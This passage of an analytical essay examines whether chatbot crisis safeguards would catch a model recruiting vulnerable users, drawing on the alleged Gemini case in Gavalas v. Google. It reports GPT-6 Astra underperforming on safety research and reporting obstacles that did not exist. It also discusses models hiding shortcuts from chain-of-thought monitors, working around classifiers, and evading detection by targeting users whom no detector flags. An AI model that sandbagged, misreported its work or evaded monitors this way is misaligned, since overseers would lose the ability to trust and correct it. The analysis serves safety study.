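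If the 26 percent increase refers to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run, though, and Google did not use the model in any product. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

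Anthropic has accidentally put this kind of pressure on its models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises the company for doing so more than once in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Redwood warns that selecting against the cheating a company can see may push a model towards cheating the company is less likely to catch. Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi doubts that practices like Google's have so far pressured models enough to make their reasoning much less informative, but thinks that monitoring it is getting harder for other reasons.

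Training against the visible signs of a behaviour can remove the signs and leave the behaviour. This doesn't always happen, since filtering did reduce harm in some of Williams and colleagues' settings. The risk is greatest when the model can drop what is penalised and still get what training rewards. If a company penalised its chatbot for telling Martin to avoid his brother, the chatbot might start encouraging him to call. It might also stop mentioning the brother and become better company late at night, which could still leave Martin less inclined to call him.

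## At what point would recruiting a distressed user raise an alarm?

The models in these experiments learned to earn good ratings but never sent anyone on an errand. Google's Gemini may have done so in 2025. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself that October after about two months of conversations with the chatbot. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. If the allegations in *Gavalas v. Google* are true, Gemini took Jonathan through all six steps from troubled user to loyal helper, while Google's systems repeatedly flagged the account.

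### The Gavalas case

Gavalas ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. Public records cited in the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* show that he was facing a domestic violence charge over an incident in January 2025, allegedly on the night his wife announced their divorce. A few months later the couple stopped paying their mortgage. Gavalas had no history of mental illness, according to the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson.

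Gavalas began using Gemini in August for things like video games and travel plans. On August 12 he tried its voice mode, which responds to emotion in the user's voice. A day later Google gave Gemini a memory of past conversations, and he was soon paying $250 a month for the most capable model.

*Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) describes chat transcripts that the Wall Street Journal reviewed. Gavalas told Gemini he was upset about problems with his wife, and it responded sympathetically. They discussed whether an AI could be sentient. He named it Xia, and it began to call him its husband. The family's lawyers contend that Gemini took on this persona without his asking. Joel Gavalas later found the chat logs, which came to 2,000 printed pages.

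The complaint makes the most serious claims. Its summary, which Wallman quotes in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence in "digital captivity" and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. Gemini also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

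According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Gavalas went to a storage area near Miami International Airport on 29 September to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that was supposed to become Gemini's body. He was armed with knives and allegedly had instructions to leave no witnesses. When no truck arrived, IBTimes UK reports, Gemini blamed government surveillance and gave him new objectives. On 1 October he went back for a medical mannequin, but the door code from Gemini didn't work. Gemini then told him that they could be together only if he died, and he killed himself the next day.

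No court has tested these claims. In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it is really about the chatbot's output and so raises free-speech questions (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). The family answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" (MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026)). In its July reply, Google described decisions about when Gemini should refuse to respond as editorial judgments (summarised in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026)). The judge appears not to have ruled by early December. A court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true, so a ruling would not establish what happened.

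### Thirty-eight flags

According to the complaint, Gavalas's account received 38 flags in five weeks. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes them as "sensitive query" markers related to self-harm and violence. Google allegedly never restricted the account, even after he uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying.

Yet the complaint, as quoted by Fortune (2026), also alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and no human ever intervened. The most likely way to reconcile this with the "sensitive query" flags is that they were recorded in a log and triggered no other action. Edelson told O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, that it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations had reached Google's human reviewers. A reviewer may therefore have read them without warning anyone, much as OpenAI banned the Tumbler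 Ridge attacker's account but didn't tell the police.

According to Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI and repeatedly pointed him to a crisis line. A spokesperson also called the conversations fantasy role-play. The 2,000 pages of transcripts partly support this. Jargon reports that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model in a fictional role play, and that it sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed. In their final conversation it directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times, but earlier that day it had told him there would be "no more detours." The complaint also contains an exchange in which Gavalas asks whether this is a role-playing experience and Gemini answers no.

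If the family is right about the flags, a detector fired dozens of times and nobody stepped in. The referrals may have come too late to stop the missions. Google doesn't date them, and the only ones that Jargon dates came in the final conversation, after both trips to the airport. The complaint says that Gemini offered no help when Gavalas wrote that day that he was terrified of dying. Any referral also came from the chatbot he called his wife, which had allegedly taught him to distrust even his father, so he had little reason to prefer a stranger on the phone.

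There was also time to act if the 38 flags were spread over five weeks. The first would have come about a month before the first mission, since the missions and Jonathan's death took up only the last four days. Joel Gavalas saw his son regularly at work during most of that month. He remembers Jonathan saying that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which struck Joel as odd but not alarming. Jonathan's parents went to the house only after he quit his job in late September and stopped answering, and by then it was too late. A message from Google in early September expressing concern about the account might have led Joel to ask more about the remark.

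The case is much weaker evidence that Gemini had aims of its own. The missions it gave the user achieved nothing, because the truck didn't come and the code didn't open the door. A model that needed a helper would also have had good reason to keep him alive. A language model that was only continuing a thriller would produce this kind of material, including the real addresses, which Edelson says made the story more convincing.

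An incompetent plan is harder to rule out, because a model that was really trying to get a body but was wrong about the truck might have written much the same messages. Other users' conversations could help distinguish such a plan from role play. A model with a stable aim should steer many users towards similar tasks, whereas in role play the tasks should vary with each user's story.

### Which steps would set something off

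Some safeguards, such as OpenAI's rule that its models should support users' relationships with other people, make the chat model less likely to take a step toward recruiting a distressed user. They don't raise an alarm if it does so anyway. An alarm requires something outside the chat model to react, for instance by flagging the account, showing a banner or alerting a relative. The table covers an adult using one of the large chatbots and relies on the makers' descriptions of those chatbots.

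| Step | Would probably raise an alarm | Probably would not | Nearest trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the vulnerability | Suicidal thoughts, threats of violence, perhaps open psychosis | Debt, loneliness, a grudge, wounded pride | Respond with empathy and suggest help |
| Building a bond | Little, apart from break reminders in long sessions | Friendly conversation every night | Avoid encouraging emotional reliance |
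| Cutting the person off | Nothing specific | Advice to put off ringing a brother | Support the user's other relationships |
| Offering a new account of their situation | Perhaps a war to free a sentient machine | "They got rid of you because you notice things" | Avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs |
| Asking for a first task | Buying weapons, planning an attack | Opening a web-hosting account, collecting a parcel | Refuse dangerous or illegal requests |
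| Keeping them loyal | A suicidal message if the relationship falters | Praise, more errands, a better mood | Avoid encouraging emotional reliance |

Martin is most likely to raise an alarm in May, when he writes that he can't see a reason to be here. His later messages may not raise one. Gavalas would have raised alarms late in the process as well as early, because his tasks involved weapons and an airport. In both cases, the middle steps, when the chatbot's opinion becomes the one that counts for the user, are the least likely to raise an alarm.

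These systems mostly don't detect loneliness or debt because neither is an emergency. Anthropic's banner in Claude has the broadest published trigger, since it may respond to emotional distress in general. But a man who calmly asks how to restructure his loans might not sound distressed, even if he would do almost anything for the money.

In March 2026, TechNet, a technology trade association, wrote to Minnesota legislators asking for a narrower trigger for crisis protections in a bill on AI in psychotherapy. It wanted "emotional distress" replaced with wording about suicidal or self-harm ideation, so that companies would know when the protections apply. That is a fair point about drafting, but a developer that built only what such a law required would have no reason to react to anything in the third column of the table.

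Widening the triggers to cover every exploitable condition wouldn't work well either, because these conditions are so common. Suppose a fifth of users are lonely and a chatbot is exploiting 10 people in every million, all of them lonely. A perfect loneliness detector would flag 200,000 people in every million, only 10 of whom are being exploited, so its flags would be almost useless as a sign of exploitation.

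Grievance and wounded pride pose a different problem, because a sympathetic answer to them looks like good service. Martin may well be right when he complains that his firm treated him badly, and a chatbot that argued with him would be cruel and annoying. Detectors for violence can pick up a grievance once it turns into a threat. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was "the architect of your pain." If it had blamed an unnamed former manager and suggested a quiet errand instead of a battle, a detector would have had much less to find.

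The rules only partly cover a sense of mission. According to the complaint, Gemini spoke to Gavalas as though it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth, which OpenAI's and Google's rules about delusions and false beliefs ought to cover. Martin's version is that people who notice things are rare and needed, which a careers adviser might also say. He could come to believe he has been chosen after many flattering messages, none of them false enough to stand out.

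The remedies that the Gavalas family wants also mostly concern acute crises. The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that the complaint faults Google for lacking alerts for psychosis and suicidal ideation. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that the family also wants a court order requiring safety features around suicide. An alert for psychosis might have flagged Jonathan in September. Features limited to suicide might have saved his life, but they would probably not have prevented the first trip to the airport.

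### Would an acute phase give people away?

These gaps arguably matter less than the table suggests. People who are vulnerable to exploitation are often in severe distress, and many of them will at some point write something that a crisis detector recognises. The detector doesn't need to recognise the flattery or the errands if it flags the same person's messages during a crisis. It may also get several chances, because someone who confides in a chatbot every day produces a lot of text for it to check.

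The cases offer some support. Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force linguist, was contemplating suicide the night he crossed into East Berlin. Gavalas's family says he set off 38 flags.

The best example for this argument is a lawsuit filed in November 2026. The parents of a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in the court papers, claim that Google's AI helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* quotes their lawyers' claim that it did so without alerting her school or parents. Emma was using a school laptop, and on 17 March the school's monitoring software detected a document titled "Funeral". The school told her parents. Her mother logged in to the account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father stepped in, according to tv3.lt's *DI programėlės mokykloje buvo užblokuotos, bet paieška liko*. Emma did not attempt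 suicide. Google says it is taking the claims very seriously and that its AI search features connect people with real-world support.

If the account is accurate, software unrelated to the chatbot raised an alarm about Emma during the acute phase, and adults who knew her acted at once. The software ran on a computer that a school was monitoring, and Martin has no such software on his laptop. The alleged coaching to hide her distress, which resembles the third step in the chain, had apparently gone on for some time without raising an alarm.

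The argument also relies on two meanings of "crisis". Recruiters look for a life crisis, such as a divorce, a dismissal or an unpayable debt, while crisis safeguards are meant to detect an emergency in which someone may die or has lost touch with reality. A life crisis often leads to an emergency but doesn't have to. Thomas Dolce did most of his spying while his wife was dying of cancer, and nothing in the published account suggests that he was suicidal. LeTellier's sources were more determined than despairing, having decided to do anything that would improve their situation.

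Timing matters as much as overlap, because an emergency before the first task gives outsiders a chance to prevent the recruitment. In accounts of the Gavalas case, open talk of suicide comes at the end, after the missions had failed, so even a perfect suicide detector could have fired three days too late to stop the airport mission. An early emergency may also pass. Martin stops sounding desperate once he feels needed, so anyone who missed his message in May may not see another.

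A detector also has to lead to something. Suppose that a chatbot could recruit 100 people, that 50 of them go through an emergency before their first task and mention it in the chat, that the detector catches 90 percent of those, and that one flag in five leads somebody to step in. These numbers are invented, but they show which assumption the argument depends on:

| What changes | Emergency in time | Flagged | Somebody steps in |
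|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 45 | 9 |
| The detector catches everyone | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Flags lead to action twice as often | 50 | 45 | 18 |
| Half as many have an emergency in time | 25 | 22 or 23 | 4 or 5 |

Better follow-up saves nine more people, compared with one for a better detector. This fits the Gavalas case, where there seem to have been plenty of flags.

The overlap between exploitable people and people in acute crisis is probably large enough to make crisis safeguards useful against recruitment, especially early on, but nobody has measured it. The most useful evidence would be the dates of flags in cases where a user carried out tasks for a chatbot. Google presumably has these dates for Gavalas. If most of his 38 flags came before 29 September, the acute phase gave ample warning and the failure was in how Google responded. If nearly all came in the last four days, the warning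 came only after he had started helping the chatbot. The family's lawyers could seek those records if the judge lets the case go ahead.

A handful of lawsuits would still give a skewed answer, because families sue after a death or a near miss. The cases that reach court are the most likely to include an emergency. A man who opened a few accounts for a chatbot, felt better and later lost interest would never appear among them, and he may not know that anything happened to him. To count people like him, companies would have to search their records for users who did things at a chatbot's request that they had no reason of their own to do, then check how many had set off a crisis flag beforehand.

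Simulated users could provide a quicker test. Researchers could write two versions of Martin that are identical except that only one ever says he can't see a reason to be here, run both through all six steps, and compare the flags, banners and alerts. A company would have to run the full test, because outsiders can't see the flags. If the Martin who never says this reached the web-hosting account without setting anything off, the safeguards would depend entirely on how many real users say something similar.

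## Would the safeguards hold if the chat model itself were misaligned?

Tests with simulated users would show how the safeguards respond when researchers script the recruiter's part. On a real service, a misaligned model would also be running some of those safeguards. When Martin writes that he can't see a reason to be here, the advice to ring someone comes from the same model that later suggests avoiding his brother. His protection therefore depends on the safeguards that don't rely on that model.

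### What each part depends on

Safe-messaging rules trained into the chat model give no independent protection, because they depend entirely on how that model behaves. A misaligned model might still follow them. It could flatter a lonely man into running errands for it and still give him the right crisis number whenever he mentions suicide. But if training has gone wrong, rules learned in that same training are a poor backup.

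The system prompt also works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60 percent of the time without a system prompt and 94 percent of the time with Claude.ai's. The margins of error are 14 and 7 points, so the gain is probably real. Written instructions can evidently make up for a lot of weak habits in a model that follows them, but they would do little about a model that ignored them when it had a reason to.

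A separate detector that reads the user's words still works when the chat model misbehaves, because the user writes each message before the model replies and the reply can't change it. The exception is a detector that shares the chat model's flaw, which could happen if a company builds both from the same underlying model or trains the detector on examples labeled by the chat model. The detector may then accept as normal anything the chat model treats as normal.

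Suppose the chat model handles 10 crises in 100 badly and the detector misses 10 in 100. If the two fail independently, both fail in only 1 case in 100. If the detector misses half of the cases that the chat model handles badly, both fail in 5 cases in 100. The detector's recall is 90 percent either way, so a company that tested only the detector wouldn't notice the difference.

A human reviewer is the most independent part of the system and can notice things that no rule mentions. Someone who opened Martin's June conversations to check on his safety might well be struck by how often the chatbot brings up his brother. But a reviewer can help only if something flags the conversation, and nothing flags Martin's conversations in June.

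The banner on Claude.ai appears whatever Claude writes, but the user reads both, and whether they seek help depends on which they trust. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. The same replies discouraged self-harm and recommended human support, so this looks like misplaced sympathy. Even so, a banner is less effective next to a reply agreeing that helplines can be disappointing.

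An outside list of helplines also guards against simple mistakes. Anthropic found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 frequently referred people with eating disorders to a US helpline that had been out of service since 2023.

| Component | What it depends on | If the model is misaligned without a plan | If the model is trying to stay unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained safe-messaging habits | The chat model | May survive | Last only as long as they suit the model |
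| System prompt | The chat model following it | Often helps | Same |
| Safety summary | A separate model to write it, the chat model to use it | Often helps | The note exists, but the chat model may disregard it |
| Detector reading the user's words | The user writing something it recognises, and no shared flaw | Works | Works, but the model may leave such users alone |
| Classifier reading replies | A rule that covers the reply | Catches blatant cases | Finds little to block |
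| Destination model | A flag, and a conversation that the first model helped to write | Good on suicide, weaker on flattery | Untested |
| Human reviewer | A flag | Works if flagged | Works if flagged |

### Taking over a conversation

The destination model's job is awkward because another model has written every reply in the conversation so far. If the router switched models in June, the destination model might inherit thirty replies in which the previous model agreed that Martin's brother has never understood him.

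Anthropic has tested something close to this. It took real conversations in which people had discussed suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles with older Claude models, which had sometimes responded badly. The users had shared these conversations anonymously through the Feedback button. Anthropic then had a newer model continue each conversation from the middle, a technique called prefilling. The newer model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, so Anthropic compares changing direction to steering a ship that is already moving.

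It ran a similar test for sycophancy, using a broad set of older conversations:

| Model | Responded appropriately on suicide and self-harm | Corrected course on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | – |

Opus 4.5 was the best of the three models tested on suicide and the worst of the three tested on sycophancy. A company that picked its destination model by the suicide results would get one that rarely undoes flattery, which is most of what has happened to Martin by June.

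The two columns aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic didn't select the sycophancy conversations for bad answers, so some of them may have needed no correction. Opus 4.5's 10 percent therefore doesn't mean that it left serious flattery uncorrected in the other 90 percent. Anthropic still sees significant room for improvement in all three models. It attributes the pattern to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

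The same models did much better in another test, where a Claude model played out a troubling scenario with them over dozens of exchanges. All three scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. So Opus 4.5 seems to flatter people little in conversations it handles from the start, but it seldom reverses the flattery when it takes over a conversation that already contains it.

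Suicide risk may be easier than flattery for a model to handle when it takes over partway through a conversation, because the user's message shows when the response has to change and the rules describe what to do next. In a flattering conversation, each reply is only slightly warmer than it should be, so no single message shows that a change is needed. The new model has to detect, without prompting, that the last thirty replies were a mistake.

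There are few newer results. In February 2026 Anthropic repeated the suicide test, and Opus 4.6 scored highest, though within the margin of error of Opus 4.5. Its replies were shorter and more direct, and they suggested help beyond national crisis lines. Anthropic also corrected its published score for Opus 4.5, because the original 70 percent came from an earlier version of that model. The two versions differed by 21 points, so a company would have to retest its destination model after every update.

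Anthropic's September 2026 results on suicide and self-harm for Fable 5.1 don't include a continuation test. But in tests on other harmful topics, Anthropic's reviewers found that during long conversations the model sometimes relaxed limits it had already set. A destination model with that weakness could respond safely at first and then gradually return to unsafe behavior.

These tests differ from a real switch in several ways. Anthropic ran them without the system prompt. That prompt made a large difference to Fable 5.1, so a finished product might recover more often. People who press a feedback button are not typical users. Most importantly, the older Claude models had made ordinary mistakes. A model that was recruiting Martin on purpose might leave a conversation with no obvious faults, and a new model would be unlikely to correct a fault it didn't recognise.

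The router that OpenAI tested in September 2025 also switched one message at a time. If Martin sends 40 messages in an evening and 2 of them go to the careful model, the usual model writes the other 38 replies. The careful model's 2 replies might still improve the others, because the pull towards consistency should work in both directions. After the careful model has told Martin that his brother sounds worried about him, the usual model reads that reply as its own and may continue in the same way. That would help if the usual model had only picked up bad habits, but a model with an aim of its own could change the subject.

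All this assumes that the conversation goes to a different model. In late 2026, ChatGPT may instead use the same model with more time to reason, which would have any flaw the original had. Anthropic does switch models for other dangers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request about hacking or biology, an older model, either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers it. An older model may lack a flaw that a newer one has, although the two come from the same company and probably share much of their training. It may also be less able to detect what a more capable model has been doing.

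A company could make the takeover easier by telling the destination model that a different model wrote the earlier replies, or by giving it a short factual note instead of the full conversation. OpenAI already has a separate model write such notes for its safety summaries. Either change should weaken the destination model's tendency to stay consistent with the earlier replies, but Anthropic's tests don't compare them. The new model would also sound less like the companion Martin knows. ChatGPT users complained about much milder changes, so he might close the chat or ask for the old model back.

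### A model that avoids attention

If the chat model were trying to hide an aim of its own, an acutely distressed user would be a bad choice of helper. A message about suicide can trigger a detector and bring in a reviewer and a relative within an hour or so, while a lonely man with debts would alert nobody. The model would do better to treat the suicidal user impeccably and recruit someone else.

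The safeguards would protect people in acute crisis, but a misaligned model would harm others instead. Criminologists call this displacement, as when burglars respond to alarms in one street by moving to the next. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* describes the general ability this requires. To avoid detection, a model would have to judge how often each kind of attempt would be discovered, and would pass up many chances to act.

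The people a misaligned model turned to would also be the ones current models serve less well. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six major models on role plays designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, such as disordered eating that a user presents as discipline or fitness.

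A misaligned model could leave out people in acute crisis and still keep nearly all of its possible helpers. If a fifth of users are lonely and 0.15 percent are suicidal, which is OpenAI's figure, the model would lose less than 1 percent of the lonely users, even if every suicidal user is also lonely.

However, each copy of the model normally sees only its own conversation. The copy that leaves Martin alone can't go and find somebody else, and its decision doesn't change how other copies treat the people they're talking to. Suppose a model would otherwise recruit ten people, four of them in acute crisis. If its copies act separately and avoid those four, they recruit six people and nobody is worse off. The total stays at ten only if the copies coordinate, or if the model needs a fixed number of helpers and tries harder elsewhere until it has them. Displacement in the strict sense therefore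 requires a more capable model than simple avoidance does.

Even if the danger does shift, any added chance of exposure is useful, because all the copies are the same model. A company that catches one copy recruiting a user can search the model's other conversations for the same pattern. It can also withdraw the model everywhere, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

Some invented numbers show how this adds up. Let each attempt on a calm user have a 1 percent chance of coming to light, and each attempt on an acutely distressed user a 5 percent chance:

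| Attempts | Chance that each comes to light | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10, on acutely distressed users | 5% | 40% |
| 10, on calm users | 1% | 10% |
| 100, on calm users | 1% | 63% |
| 100, on calm users who sometimes have a later emergency | 1.2% | 70% |

The first two rows show why the model has reason to avoid people in acute crisis, and the last two show why avoiding them may not be enough. A calm user can become desperate later, perhaps because of what the chatbot has asked of him, and his message then leads a reviewer to a conversation that the model had expected nobody to read. The model can't reliably predict which users will do this. Even a small increase in the risk of discovery per person makes large-scale recruiting riskier for the model, and if it responds by recruiting fewer people, it does less harm.

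The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which favors the safeguards. Reviewers who look only for suicide risk may read a hundred such conversations and miss the recruiting in every one. The reply depends on someone understanding what was flagged. In the Gavalas case, if the complaint is right, 38 flags led to no intervention.

Displacement also makes good test scores harder to interpret. A model that took care to treat suicidal users well would score highly on DistressBench, OpenAI's evaluations and Anthropic's continuation tests. High scores would still be good news for people in crisis, but they would provide almost no evidence of how the model treats Martin in June.

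Recent models are also better at telling when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the model's audit conversations, a reading of its internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

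The evidence on current models is mildly reassuring. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. But thezvi notes that Argon is much more aware of being tested than its predecessors, and quotes it deciding against one trick because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." If that was its real reason, fear of exposure can restrain a model, which the reply to the displacement argument depends on. However, the same model might not hold back if it thought no one was studying it.

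Reading a model's internal activity could in principle reveal what the model conceals in its replies. Anthropic already runs monitors that do this, but Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### A model without a plan

A model that has merely learned to please people has no reason to avoid users whose messages could set off a crisis detector. If ratings have taught it to flatter, it will flatter those users as readily as anyone else. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot gave harmful advice to the users who were most dependent on it. These users are probably more likely than most to write something that a crisis detector recognises.

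Several imperfect safeguards can also protect better together than alone when the model isn't working against them. The system prompt corrects some replies, a classifier blocks some of the worst, and a destination model handles some of the messages in between. If each of three safeguards independently stopped half of the harmful replies, one in eight would get through. A model trying to stay unnoticed would concentrate on harmful replies that all three tend to miss, so one in eight would be far too low an estimate.

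Unplanned misconduct also seems more common than planned misconduct at present. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. In those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, and the monitoring found no long-running strategic deception. Anthropic also reports that the model is unusually good at completing side tasks undetected in tests, which it treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

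But misconduct can be hard to see even when nothing suggests a plan. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, filtering out blatant manipulation left subtler manipulation in place. A November 2026 report from OpenAI, whose findings thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes something similar in a far stronger model. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-6 Astra safety research to do, they noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. It completed about 16 percent of the hidden requirements when the task was described as AI capabilities work and about 10 percent when it was described as safety research.

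In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50 percent, so extra safety instructions don't always help. One researcher quoted by thezvi sees no evidence of a strategy and thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds such tasks sketchy but avoids refusing them openly.

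A chatbot could fail Martin in the same quiet way. It might never break a rule by telling him to avoid his brother, but give him slightly worse help each time he asks how to reconcile. A reply classifier would find nothing to block, and Martin would conclude that reconciliation was hopeless.

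## Which users and products do the safeguards not reach?

Everything so far assumes that Martin talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose makers add detectors, helplines and sometimes human reviewers to the chat model. He could instead use a companion app or run a free model on his own laptop. He could also start on ChatGPT and leave once its safeguards annoyed him.

### Companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. Users come for that bond, so a company that discouraged it would be working against its own business. A misaligned AI trying to recruit users would have to build the same bond.

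Brewster and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, compared 15 companion platforms with 10 general assistants. This is the October 2025 study of simulated teenagers mentioned earlier. According to Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis*, the researchers used case studies from medical education to play teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. HealthDay (2025) gives the results for the 75 conversations:

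| What the chatbot did | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Responded with empathy | 42.2% | 93.3% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed professional care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |

The 11.1 percent is 5 of 45 conversations. Only 7 of the 15 companion platforms had a content policy on self-harm, while all 10 assistants did. The companion platforms also tend to be much smaller, with a median of 1.8 million visits a month, compared with about 152 million for the assistants. Brewster cautioned in Science News that the team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians, so the study doesn't establish how good either type of chatbot is in absolute terms.

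*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products through their public interfaces, so the results reflect any instructions the companies had added to the underlying models. An AI model played six invented people in Singapore, including teenagers and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. A second AI model checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or displacing the user's human relationships.

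| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4 percent for the companion apps and 82.9 percent for the general chatbots. Character.AI's characters fully recognised the danger in 61.7 to 88.3 percent of conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, but in only 16.7 to 28.3 percent once the user had a plan.

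Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, recognised the crisis in 85 percent of its conversations but still did about as badly as the companion apps. This suggests that whether a product is labelled a general chatbot or a companion app is a poor guide to its safety.

The exact percentages depend on a single AI judge, GPT-5.4, made by the same company as one of the better-scoring products. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but not the judge's marks. The judge read only the transcripts, so it may have missed crisis pop-ups that appeared outside the chat. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Character.AI and Claude, and Brewster and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method.

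A companion app would probably offer someone like Martin less protection in May, when he is openly desperate, and no more in August. Character.AI also hosts tens of millions of characters written by its users. A character could isolate Martin because of the model, because of the company's instructions, or because a stranger wrote it to be possessive.

### Developer access and open weights

Programmers can build their own apps on the large models through a developer interface, which takes in text and returns a reply. These apps don't include the crisis banner described earlier, which is part of Claude.ai, or the router and Trusted Contact, which are part of ChatGPT. They rely on the behavior the model learned in training, plus whatever the developer adds. The trained behavior may not be enough, since Claude Fable 5.1's answers about suicide were much worse without Claude.ai's system prompt.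 The company that makes the model can still check the text that passes through its servers, but it usually has no direct contact with the user and no place to show a helpline.

Developers can also keep access to a model after it is retired from the consumer app. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that developers could still use a November 2024 version of GPT-4o in August 2026, six months after OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT, though OpenAI had removed the version closest to the one ChatGPT users knew.

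Open-weight models can lack even more of these safeguards. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. No company needs to see the conversation, so there may be no outside detector, no reviewer and no account to flag. The copy keeps its trained behavior, but anyone who can retrain it can remove that behavior.

The loss matters even more if the model is misaligned, because its maker can't search conversations on private computers for signs that it is recruiting users, or recall copies that people have downloaded. The main limit on this risk is that most lonely people won't go to the trouble of installing a model themselves. But a small developer can put an open-weight model into an ordinary phone app, and a user would have no reason to know the difference.

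### The legal floor

Laws could require safeguards from companies that wouldn't otherwise build them. In the United States, those laws come from the states. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would bar minors from companion chatbots. It passed a Senate committee 22–0 in April 2026. In August, another Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills that compete with a House-passed package, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December.

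New York's companion law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025) explains that the law covers systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must take reasonable measures to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours.

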